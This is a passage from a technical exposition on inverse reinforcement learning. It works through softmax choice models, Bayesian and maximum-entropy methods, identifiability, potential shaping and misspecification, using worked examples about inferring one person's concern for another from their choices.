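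Economists and computer scientists arrived at softmax separately. In the economists' version, the actor always picks what is best for her at that moment, but her payoffs include small, temporary influences that the observer can't see, drawn at random from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. In the machine-learning version, the actor gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable her choices are. Kang proves that, once the scales are matched, the two versions produce the same policy and the same distribution of records. An observer therefore can't tell from Alice's choices whether she refused once because she needed bus fare that day or because her behaviour is somewhat random. The difference matters to anyone judging her, because refusing for a good reason is not a lapse.

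### Updating on four choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used softmax to turn IRL into a problem of weighing evidence. Instead of returning one reward function, their method returns a probability for each. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward function R after seeing the record is

P(R | record) ∝ P(record | R) × P(R)

where P(R) is the prior, meaning the probability the observer gave R beforehand, and P(record | R) multiplies together the softmax probabilities of the recorded actions. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

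This is easy to do by hand for Alice. Fix β at 1 and suppose that her λ is 0, 0.6 or 1, with equal odds. Giving is worth 10λ and keeping is worth 5, so she gives with probability

P(give) = 1/(1 + exp(−(10λ − 5)))

The probability of her record is P(give)³ × (1 − P(give)), for three gifts and one refusal.

| λ | P(give) | Probability of the record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 | about 0 |
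| 0.6 | 0.731 | 0.105 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.06 |

The posterior probability of each λ is the probability of the record under that λ divided by the sum of these probabilities, 0.112. The three gifts almost completely rule out a λ of 0, and the single refusal is most of the evidence against a λ of 1. The observer can also use the posterior to predict Alice's next choice, and the probability that she will give is about 0.75.

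The posterior of 0.94 for λ = 0.6 would change if the observer considered more than these three candidates. The record has a probability of 0.0625 at λ = 0.5, so adding that candidate gives it a posterior of 0.36 and lowers the posterior for λ = 0.6 to 0.60. The result also depends on the observer's assumed value of β. A later section explains how errors in β lead to errors in λ.

The order of the choices does not affect the calculation, because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the actor follows a fixed policy that does not respond to earlier events. If Alice gave three times and then stopped because Bob had never thanked her, the result would be the same as if she had made those choices in any other order.

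If every situation in a kitchen has its own reward, there are too many possible reward functions for the observer to list. Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk instead. At each step, their program compares its current reward function with a slightly different one and calculates how probable each is given the record. If the new one is more probable, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new one's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. They prove that this happens reasonably fast when the prior is uniform and the rewards are small enough.

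The prior expresses what the observer already knows. A Laplace prior, for example, favours rewards close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the actor's policy is optimal and completely known, the most probable reward function under this prior is the one Ng and Russell's method returns. In tests on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 situations, Ramachandran and Amir's method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did. The simulated actors in these tests were imperfect, and the older method handles imperfect actors badly.

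Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe this method's way of combining policies and rewards as ad hoc. In their exploratory runs, it improved only slightly on whatever reward function it started from. Their own version also puts a prior on β and estimates it along with the reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the idea of matching feature counts. Many different patterns of behaviour produce the same counts, and they proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which matches the record while favouring no path beyond what the match requires. The solution has the form

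P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f is the path's total of each feature, θ is the list of reward weights and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely.

The best weights are those that make the record most probable, and the observer can find them by following the slope of the log-probability:

slope = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

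The expected counts are those that the current weights would produce. If the actor collects more of something than expected, the observer raises the weight on it, and if she collects less, the observer lowers it.

Alice's weight on her own money is fixed at 1, so the observer only has to learn λ. Bob received $30 over the four choices. The observer starts with λ at 0, where softmax predicts that Bob would receive $0.27, so the slope is 29.73. If the observer moves λ by a hundredth of the slope each time, its guesses are 0, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.61. At 0.61 the predicted total is $30 and the loop stops. This is close to the Bayesian result, but the observer didn't need a list of candidates.

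Longer tasks have too many paths to add up one by one. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the ends of the paths, computing for each situation the total weight of all paths onward from it. The ratios between these weights give the probability of each action. They then work forwards from the actor's starting position, using these probabilities to calculate how often she can be expected to reach each situation.

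For a single choice, the path model is the same as the softmax model above. Over several steps, it can differ from the version Ramachandran and Amir used, which applies softmax to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. Applying softmax to each action gives the route with a different first turn a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas the path model gives each route a probability of one third.

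This can change an estimate of concern. Suppose a cook can put an onion in her own pot or leave it at the near or far end of the counter, and all three options are equally good for her. The path model predicts two passes for every onion she keeps. If she passes half the time, an observer using this model will conclude that she slightly dislikes passing, by about 0.69 units of reward. An observer that models her as first choosing between pot and counter will find no preference.

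Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on GPS records they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road segment by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3 per cent for action-by-action softmax and 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

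The gain over the other softmax model is small but statistically significant. The test measured prediction, so it doesn't show whether the fitted weights match the drivers' true weights, which are unknown. Still, the fitted model put turns and road types on a common scale of seconds. λ is the same sort of exchange rate, expressing the value of Bob's dollars in terms of Alice's.

The guarantees are strongest when the result of each action is certain, because the log-probability then has a single peak and following the slope upward leads to the best weights. When results are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on what people do. That may be reasonable for taxi routes, but it is less so for a cook whose colleague might walk off. Later work, including the adversarial method below, mostly uses a revised form called maximum causal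 entropy.

### Neural networks

A weighted sum of features can't express a preference such as "pass the onion if his hands are empty and his pot isn't full" unless somebody has made that combination into a feature. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that takes the features of a situation and outputs its reward. The slope becomes

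slope = (observed visits − expected visits) × (change in reward per change in network weight)

The bracket is the difference, for each situation, between how often the actor went there and how often the current rewards imply they would. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, uses this difference to work out how to change the network's weights, so that the reward rises for situations the actor visited more than expected and falls for those they visited less. In each round, the program runs the network to get the rewards, solves for the softmax policy, calculates the expected visits and passes the difference back through the network.

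Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, using demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. The method matched the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and beat them on a new one where the reward depended on complicated combinations of features. But a more flexible reward function can fit the same record in more ways. A flexible enough network could explain Alice's gifts by a reward for an incidental detail, such as the time of day.

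The network still needs a complete model of the environment and a full solution in every round. Adversarial IRL avoids both by training two systems against each other. In the version by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one system is a policy that tries to behave like the actor. The other, called a discriminator, looks at a step and estimates the probability that it came from the real record:

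D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program repeatedly trains D to distinguish real steps from imitations, then trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Once the policy's steps are indistinguishable from the actor's, f contains the information about her reward.

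If f can take any form, it measures how much better each action is than the actor's average in that particular environment, so it may be useless in a kitchen with a different layout. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s), which depends only on the situation, and a term γh(s′) − h(s), which accounts for the value of moving from situation s to the next one, s′. They prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the situation, that each action in a given situation always has the same result, and that the environment meets a technical condition on how its situations connect.

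The guarantee covers only rewards that come from situations, which matters for measuring concern. It applies to a cook who values her colleague having an onion, but not to one who enjoys the act of giving, because her reward comes from an action.

### Classification and regression

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made parts of this simpler. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that, under softmax choice, the logarithm of how often the actor chooses each action, R(s, a) = log π(a | s), is a reward function that explains her behaviour perfectly. The observer can estimate those frequencies by classification, for which there are many good tools, without repeatedly guessing rewards and solving for behaviour.

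A reward function obtained this way is one of many that fit, and the next section explains why. To pick one, the observer has to add something it knows. The paper uses a rule of the form "the average reward in situation s, over a chosen mix of actions μ, is g(s)". The simplest case is an anchor, a single action whose reward the observer knows, such as doing nothing. The observer then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ × (expected Q in the next situation, with actions drawn from μ)

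by fitting a regression repeatedly, and the reward is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) over μ) + g(s)

The regressions separate what an action is worth in itself from what it leads to.

Alice's choices have no later consequences, so the regression step is unnecessary. She gave 75 per cent of the time and kept the money 25 per cent of the time, and the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.29 and −1.39. If keeping is the anchor, with a known reward of 5, the reward for giving is 5 + (−0.29 + 1.39), or 6.10. Giving puts $10 in Bob's hands, so λ is 0.61, the same answer that maximum entropy reached in four steps. This estimate depends on the anchor's known reward. If the observer had set the reward for keeping at 0, it would have found that giving is worth 1.10 more than keeping, but could not have converted that into a λ without knowing what $5 is worth to Alice.

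The paper proves that the error in the recovered reward is bounded by the errors in the two steps, and that with suitable classifiers and regressions the part due to limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded transitions. The result requires softmax choice with a known scale, a correct anchor, and a record that covers the situations and actions the rule for μ refers to. The actor must also sometimes take every action. One term in the bound grows with 1/√p, where p is the probability of the rarest action, so if a cook passes an onion only one time in a hundred, that term is ten times as large as it would be if p were 1.

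In simulations, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* estimated rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on seeing the anchor action often. With 200 simulated demonstrations and a rare anchor, the correlation between estimated and true rewards was 0.66, against 0.46 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, both reached 0.73. Another test, which didn't need an anchor action, combined a record of behaviour with a separate record of situations and how well things turned out, without the actions. With 5,000 demonstrations in the second record, the average squared error was about half that of the new method using an anchor alone. Something similar might work for the cooks if one set of shifts had been filmed and the cooks had rated another, though the ratings would have to measure the same reward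 that drives their choices.

The logarithm trick also shows that a good fit may be little evidence for the behaviour model. Any policy that gives every action some probability is a softmax policy for some reward function, so an observer that allows all reward functions can never discover that softmax is the wrong model. The λ model is more restrictive and can fail to fit the data, as it did in List's dictator games.

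### How quickly the error falls

The number of choices an observer needs to estimate λ depends on how quickly the error shrinks as data is added. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses this for a form of maximum-entropy IRL in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of independent demonstrations. The excess mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for comparable measures of mismatch fell only as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data now guarantees a hundredfold improvement instead of a tenfold one.

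For Alice, this agrees with ordinary statistics. With β at 1 and a true λ near 0.61, the standard error of the estimate after n choices is about 1/√(18.75n), which is 0.12 after four choices and 0.06 after sixteen. The squared error therefore falls as 1/n.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can beat this rate when the results of actions are certain and the model is correct. The proof of the fast rate requires that any change in the weights would change the behaviour, and its constants depend on how much the behaviour would change. If Alice's λ were 1, she would give more than 99 per cent of the time, and a slightly different λ would hardly change her choices. The observer would need about 28 times as many choices to reach the same precision, and would do better to offer her a choice in which giving cost more.

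The estimate converges at the same rate even if the model is wrong, but it converges on the best-fitting weights, which may not be the true ones. If the features leave out a motive such as Alice's wish not to look mean, observing more choices makes the estimate of λ more precise but leaves it too high.

The theory is less complete when actions have uncertain results. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood might then use the data more efficiently, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and a program that follows the slope may stop at one that is not the highest. The alternative that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse has a single best value and keeps the 1/n rate, but it may need more demonstrations. They leave open whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute in these cases, and they have not yet tested the rates in experiments.

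## Why one behaviour fits many rewards

In the easiest case, the observer watches a single actor who follows the behaviour model exactly. It has an unlimited record of what she does, and it knows how the kitchen works and how much she discounts later rewards. It can then work out her policy perfectly. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Her reward function is not identifiable, even in this ideal case. Human error, which a later section covers, adds to the ambiguity but doesn't cause it.

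### Zero rewards and rescaling

As the previous section noted, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour if the actor always does what is best for her. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial solution, which rewards whatever the actor does and nothing else. A cook who always passes onions would then value passing them for its own sake, whoever received them.

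Doubling every reward doesn't change the best action either. This doesn't prevent us from measuring concern, because λ is a ratio that stays the same when both payoffs double.

Softmax choice removes some of this ambiguity. A softmax actor would behave at random if her reward function were zero, and would make fewer mistakes if her rewards were doubled. The observer can infer the scale of her rewards from how often she makes mistakes only if it knows the consistency parameter β, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves her behaviour unchanged.

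Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward function can't be detected under each model of behaviour. A perfect actor shows only which actions are best, so the ones she rejects could be slightly worse or disastrous. A softmax actor sometimes takes the worse action, and how often she does so shows how much worse it is. Her behaviour still doesn't reveal two kinds of change, those that move reward between steps and those that move it between the possible results of a single action.

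### Potential shaping

Moving reward between steps is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. Take any function φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and E averages over the possible ones. The actor gets a bonus for entering a situation with a high potential and pays it back when she leaves. Entering s′ adds γφ(s′). Leaving it one step later subtracts φ(s′), which is worth γφ(s′) after one step of discounting, so the two cancel. Over any course of events the only thing left is −φ(s₀), the potential of the starting situation, and she can do nothing about that.

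The same calculation for a single choice gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − φ(s), so the values of all actions available in a situation shift by the same amount. Perfect choice and softmax choice both depend only on the differences between these values, so neither changes.

In a small example kitchen, a cook stands at the store with an onion. She can put it in her own pot or walk over to her colleague, where she can hand him the onion or walk back. The episode ends when the onion leaves her hands, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and every action is deterministic. The original reward function gives 0.6 for putting the onion in her own pot and 1 for handing it over. The shaped version assigns a potential of 0.5 to standing beside the colleague with an onion and 0 to every other state.

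| Where she is | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the store | Use own pot | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At the store | Walk to colleague | 0 | 0.45 |
| Beside colleague | Hand over onion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Beside colleague | Walk back | 0 | −0.5 |

Walking over is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 with the shaped rewards, compared with 0.6 from her own pot. Once she is beside him, handing over the onion beats walking back by 0.19 in both versions. Under either reward function, a perfect cook would deliver the onion every time, and a softmax cook with a β of 10 would set off towards her colleague 95 per cent of the time.

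The two reward functions describe different people. In the shaped version, half of her apparent pleasure in helping is now pleasure in walking over to him. If the potential is 1, the handover gives her no reward, but she likes going over to him and hates walking away still holding the onion. If it is 1.5, she dislikes handing over the onion (a reward of −0.5) but still does it every time. An observer that measured her concern by the reward for the handover could therefore get any number, including a negative one.

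Now suppose a delivery of crates blocks the way, so stepping towards the colleague leaves her where she was. Under the original rewards, she gives up and uses her own pot. Under the shaped rewards, each attempt gives her a reward of 0.45 and trying for ever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5, so the observer would predict that she keeps walking into the crates.

The absurd prediction arises because the observer attached the bonus to walking. If it had attached the bonus to arriving, a failed attempt would earn nothing and the two reward functions would again lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved, as Cao and colleagues note, that this second kind of shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But every attempt succeeded in the old kitchen, so the observer can't tell from the record which version is right.

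Cao and colleagues also prove that, for the entropy version of softmax choice, these are the only reward functions that fit. Every reward function that depends on the situation and action and explains a policy π has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the situation. This is the logarithm formula from the previous section with shaping added, taking φ = −v. Counting gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per situation. In the small kitchen the observer has two probabilities from which to infer four rewards.

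An anchor action fills this gap exactly, because it supplies one known reward per situation. Kang traces the idea to a 2002 result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If the observer knew that using her own pot was worth 0.6 and walking back was worth 0, the reward for the handover could only be 1. The observer would have to learn the 0.6 and the 0 from something other than her behaviour.

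### When an action can turn out in several ways

Suppose the cook slides an onion along a wet counter, and half the time it reaches her colleague and half the time it falls on the floor. Her choice depends on the average value she places on the two results. If that average is 1, she may be trying to help, valuing an onion in his hands at 2 and one on the floor at 0, or she may enjoy the mess and have those values reversed. She would slide onions equally often in either case. Once the counter is dry and every onion reaches him, a cook who wants to help slides more of them, while one who enjoys the mess stops.

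*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example on a slippery grid, where a step to the right may also drift up or down. Two different reward functions both give an average reward of 1 for going right on this grid, but when the floor stops being slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. This ambiguity arises only if the reward can depend on how an action turns out, and concern for someone else is largely about how things turn out for them.

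### Situations the actor never reaches

A record of behaviour contains no information about choices the actor never had to make. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax actor's record does not constrain the rewards in situations the actor could not reach. If a person could never have got near anyone in need, an observer cannot tell from her record what she would do there.

A perfect actor also avoids many situations she could reach, and the observer can learn a little from this. Suppose the small kitchen also has a door to a room where an apprentice is struggling with the washing-up, and the cook never goes through it. Going there takes one step and can't be worth more to her than the 0.9 she gets by taking the onion to her colleague, so being there is worth at most 1. Helping the apprentice might be worth 0.99 to her, almost as much as helping her colleague. It might also be worth nothing,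 or she might wish him harm. If the door had been locked, the observer wouldn't even know the upper limit.

The people who left home before a fund-raiser called are a real example of chosen absence. Their absence was informative because the researchers knew about the flyer. Camera footage of only who answered the door would not have shown that the absence was a choice.

A learning program will still return a reward for the washing-up room. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the recorded situations differ greatly from those where the reward will be used, the result mostly reflects the program's built-in biases. With a prior that favours rewards near zero, the program would set the reward for helping the apprentice to zero. A reader could mistake this for evidence that the cook doesn't care about him.

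The λ model instead fills the gap by assuming that the cook gives the same weight to her colleague's burnt hand as to his soup. That may be a sensible guess, but it can't be tested with the record of onions.

### What narrows the set

Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because a bonus now can cancel a loss later. This fails if the actor's circumstances change so that the two no longer cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function can be identified, up to a constant added everywhere, by observing two softmax actors who share it but have different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities.

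If the shift in the small kitchen could end at any step with a probability of four in nine, the effect on the cook would be the same as cutting γ from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the original rewards, walking over would then be worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 from her own pot. Under the shaped rewards it would be worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. With a β of 10, a cook with the original rewards would set off 27 per cent of the time and a cook with the shaped rewards 73 per cent, so a fairly short record would separate them.

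A fixed closing time can also distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones, without a second actor. Nothing after the last step can offset its reward, so walking over then is worth only its immediate reward. A cook with the original rewards would walk over at that step about once in 400 times, and one with the shaped rewards nearly one time in five. Cao and colleagues prove that a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final situation is worth, the actor can reach every situation, and her actions lead to sufficiently varied results.

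Whether two environments differ enough is hard to tell from the condition in that paper. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into one that a computer can check. For each action a, the program writes the two blocks

I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ

side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. It then stacks these rows for all the actions. With n situations the resulting matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of them are independent. The missing one corresponds to the constant. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations, the count was 35 every time, as required.

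Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good estimate from limited data. If the discount factor fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, the shaping in the table would change the value of walking over by 0.005, and the observer would need a very long record to detect the difference. Collecting more data only from the original kitchen wouldn't help. The fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove weights each error by how much it affects the fit to behaviour, so an error with no effect on behaviour gets zero weight and need never shrink.

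*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, considers an observer that can choose the environments. Such an observer can find the reward to within ε, apart from differences the paper treats as superficial. The number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations, so doubling the number of situations adds only a fixed number of environments. An observer of third parties usually has no such control and has to wait for the environment to change.

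These results also assume that everyone observed has the same reward function. That may be reasonable for drivers crossing a city, but it is doubtful for concern, which varies between people and between relationships. Rolland and colleagues mention an alternative that suits the kitchen better, which is to observe one person while her environment changes. The observer can also watch her with different partners, as a later section discusses.

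Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many actors the observer sees, the full reward is never identifiable if the situation includes something no one can influence, such as the weather. A cook may be happier on dry days, but she can't make the rain stop, so this preference doesn't affect her choices. Likewise, if her colleague is grieving and nothing she does will change how he feels, an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she cares.

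Restricting the reward to a few known features often helps. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls on its own. With 400 situations, the matrix needed 799 independent columns but had only 552, so the reward was not identifiable. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the weights became exactly identifiable.

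The λ model is a restriction of this kind. In the small kitchen, suppose the cook values only the onion in her own pot, at 0.6, and the onion her colleague receives, at λ. Walking over is then worth 0.9λ. Her behaviour shows that this exceeds the value of her own pot by 0.3, so λ must be 1. The model excludes the shaped alternatives because it assumes that she neither enjoys walking over nor hates walking away. If she does either, the observer will get a unique but wrong answer.

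### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't always need the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Suppose a kitchen robot must decide whether to leave the path between the two cooks clear. Both columns of the table predict that she will keep carrying onions along it, so the robot should leave it clear, whatever her reason. But if the manager wants to know whether she would look after her colleague when he is ill, he needs to know whether she values her colleague's having the onion or only likes walking over to him.

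Skalse and Abate prove that when softmax is the right model of the actor, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. If the actor is perfect, the reward functions that fit have the same best policy but may rank the others differently. A robot that can't carry out the best policy and must choose between two inferior ones could therefore choose the worse one.

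As the first section noted, such guarantees can fail once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change can be enough, because potentials can be arbitrarily large. If standing beside the colleague has a potential of −100, the cook's reward is −90 for walking over and 101 for the handover. At a γ of 0.9, this doesn't change what she does. At 0.89, walking over is worth −90 + 0.89 × 101 = −0.11, so the observer would predict that she keeps the onion. Under the original rewards, walking over is worth 0.89, so she still delivers the onion.

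Hardly anyone would find such a cook plausible, and the proof concerns the worst case. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance can avoid the problem, but only if the true one is not among them.

An inferred reward is more likely to predict behaviour in a new environment when the observer has seen several others. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two environments give the right policy in a third exactly when observing an actor in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the actor. The actor cannot affect the wind, so the reward could never be identified. But after four actors had been observed under different wind patterns, further actors added no information, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under a new wind pattern. In the firm model, observing behaviour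 at two levels of volatility was also enough to predict it at a third, far higher level, even without the three known features.

### Reporting a set or a single reward

Most of the methods in the previous section return one reward function, and the user may never learn how many others fit the behaviour equally well. Some recent methods return all of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with a limit on how far each actor may fall short of the best possible behaviour. They then rule out any reward function under which an actor would have exceeded that limit. The feasible set contains the reward functions that remain after this test is applied to every actor, so adding actors can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

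The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated actor knew only one of them. Error was defined as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. The method's error fell from 0.389 with one actor to 0.043 with 20, while a maximum-entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

To get a single reward function for that comparison, Kim and colleagues had to add a rule favouring rewards that separate the actors from a much worse baseline policy. Without such a rule, the set still includes the constant reward, which rates all behaviour equally. Somebody must also set limits on each actor's shortcomings, and a limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward. The method also assumes that everybody shares one true reward, which is a problem when inferring concern. If it treats a generous cook and a selfish one as imperfect versions of the same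 person, the remaining rewards may describe neither of them.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a least-squares rule to define one standard representative of the set. This gives the program a unique target, and they prove limits on how far its estimate will be from that target for a given amount of data. They state that the rule selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

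The small kitchen illustrates the drawback of such a rule. Suppose the observer uses a simplified version and picks the compatible reward function whose four entries have the smallest sum of squares. Its entries are 0.16 for handing over the onion, almost exactly 0 for walking over, −0.15 for using her own pot and −0.16 for walking back. These predict her behaviour in this kitchen as well as the original rewards do. But the reward for the handover has fallen from 1 to 0.16, and she now appears to dislike cooking her own soup. If the observer applied the same rule to another cook in a different kitchen, comparing the two handover rewards would not show which cook cared more.

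## When the observed people make mistakes

In the previous section, the actor followed the observer's behaviour model exactly. But real people overlook things, forget, put things off and act out of habit, and an observer whose model leaves this out will mistake these failings for preferences. For example, the observer may conclude that a kind but unobservant cook is selfish, or mistake a selfish cook's helpful habits for kindness.

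### Concern and consistency

Alice again chooses between keeping $5 and giving Bob $10. As calculated earlier, she gives 73 per cent of the time if her λ is 0.6 and her consistency parameter β is 1. If her λ is 1 and her β is 0.2, giving is worth five times as much more to her than keeping, but she is only a fifth as consistent, and she again gives 73 per cent of the time. Softmax depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so every pair that satisfies

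β(10λ − 5) = 1

fits her record equally well. A λ of 1.5 fits if β is 0.1, and a λ of 0.51 fits if β is 10. Watching her make the same choice a thousand times would not separate them.

A different choice would. Suppose her gift now brings Bob only $5. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 1, she loses 2 by giving and does it 12 per cent of the time. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, she is indifferent and gives half the time. If L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of her odds of giving in the two choices, then L₁ = β(10λ − 5) and L₂ = β(5λ − 5), which gives

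β = (L₁ − 2L₂)/5 and λ = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − 2L₂)

This works only if β is the same for both choices. If Alice thinks harder about one than the other, there are three unknowns but only two equations.

Many programs avoid the problem by fixing β in advance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong guess about the actor's randomness only rescales the reward function. Rescaling leaves λ unchanged, but only if the observer estimates both of Alice's weights. Suppose she has a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, and the observer assumes a β of 1. From the two choices, it will estimate that she values her own dollar and Bob's at 0.2 each, so the ratio is still correct. If it has also fixed the weight on her own dollar at 1, it can't rescale both weights, and its best fit to equal numbers of the two choices is a λ of about 0.71. More data will only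 increase its confidence in that figure.

### Tolerable and harmful errors

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out how far this tolerance extends when the observer has unlimited data and can choose any reward function that fits. If the inferred reward function has to rank all policies correctly, an observer that assumes softmax choice can be wrong only about β. If the reward function only has to identify the best policy, the actor need not follow softmax at all, provided that she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. If the observer instead assumes perfect choice, any departure from that assumption can lead it to the wrong best policy.

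Assuming the wrong discount factor distorts the estimate of λ under all the standard models. Suppose Bob's $10 reaches him ten steps after Alice's choice, and she discounts by 0.95 a step. With a λ of 1, giving is worth about 6 to her, so with a β of 1 she gives 73 per cent of the time, as before. An observer that thinks she doesn't discount will mistake her impatience for less concern for Bob and put her λ at 0.6. One that thinks she discounts by 0.9 a step will overestimate her impatience, and so her concern, and put her λ at 1.72.

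The general proof relies on potential shaping, whose bonuses and losses cancel only at the discount factor the observer assumes. The same paper notes that researchers often choose this number rather arbitrarily. It presumes that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies but leaves the question open, and the previous section's example of the cook with a potential of −100 gives reason to doubt it. A wrong model of the environment causes similar problems. On realistic errors in the behaviour model, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced them.

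### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't learn both the rewards and the behaviour model from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. They suppose that the observer already knows the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

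Their first result is that any reward function fits any policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always does what the cook does will produce her behaviour whether the observer pairs it with love for her colleague, malice or indifference. Watching her in more kitchens can't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

Some of these splits are very crude. The cook may value nothing and follow her policy by rote. She may get a reward of 1 for whatever she does and maximise it perfectly, or a reward of −1 and minimise it perfectly. Every more sensible split also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a cook wants her colleague to eat and is fairly good at bringing it about, her behaviour also fits a cook who wants him to go hungry and is equally good at defeating her own purposes. In the softmax model, changing the sign of both β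 and the rewards leaves every probability the same. For example, an Alice with a β of −1 who values her own dollar at −1 and Bob's at −0.6 gives 73 per cent of the time, as does an Alice with a β of 1 who values them at 1 and 0.6.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The crude splits add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The mirror image of the true split needs only two more minus signs than the true split does. An observer who prefers short programs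 therefore can't tell whether a person is kind or malicious.

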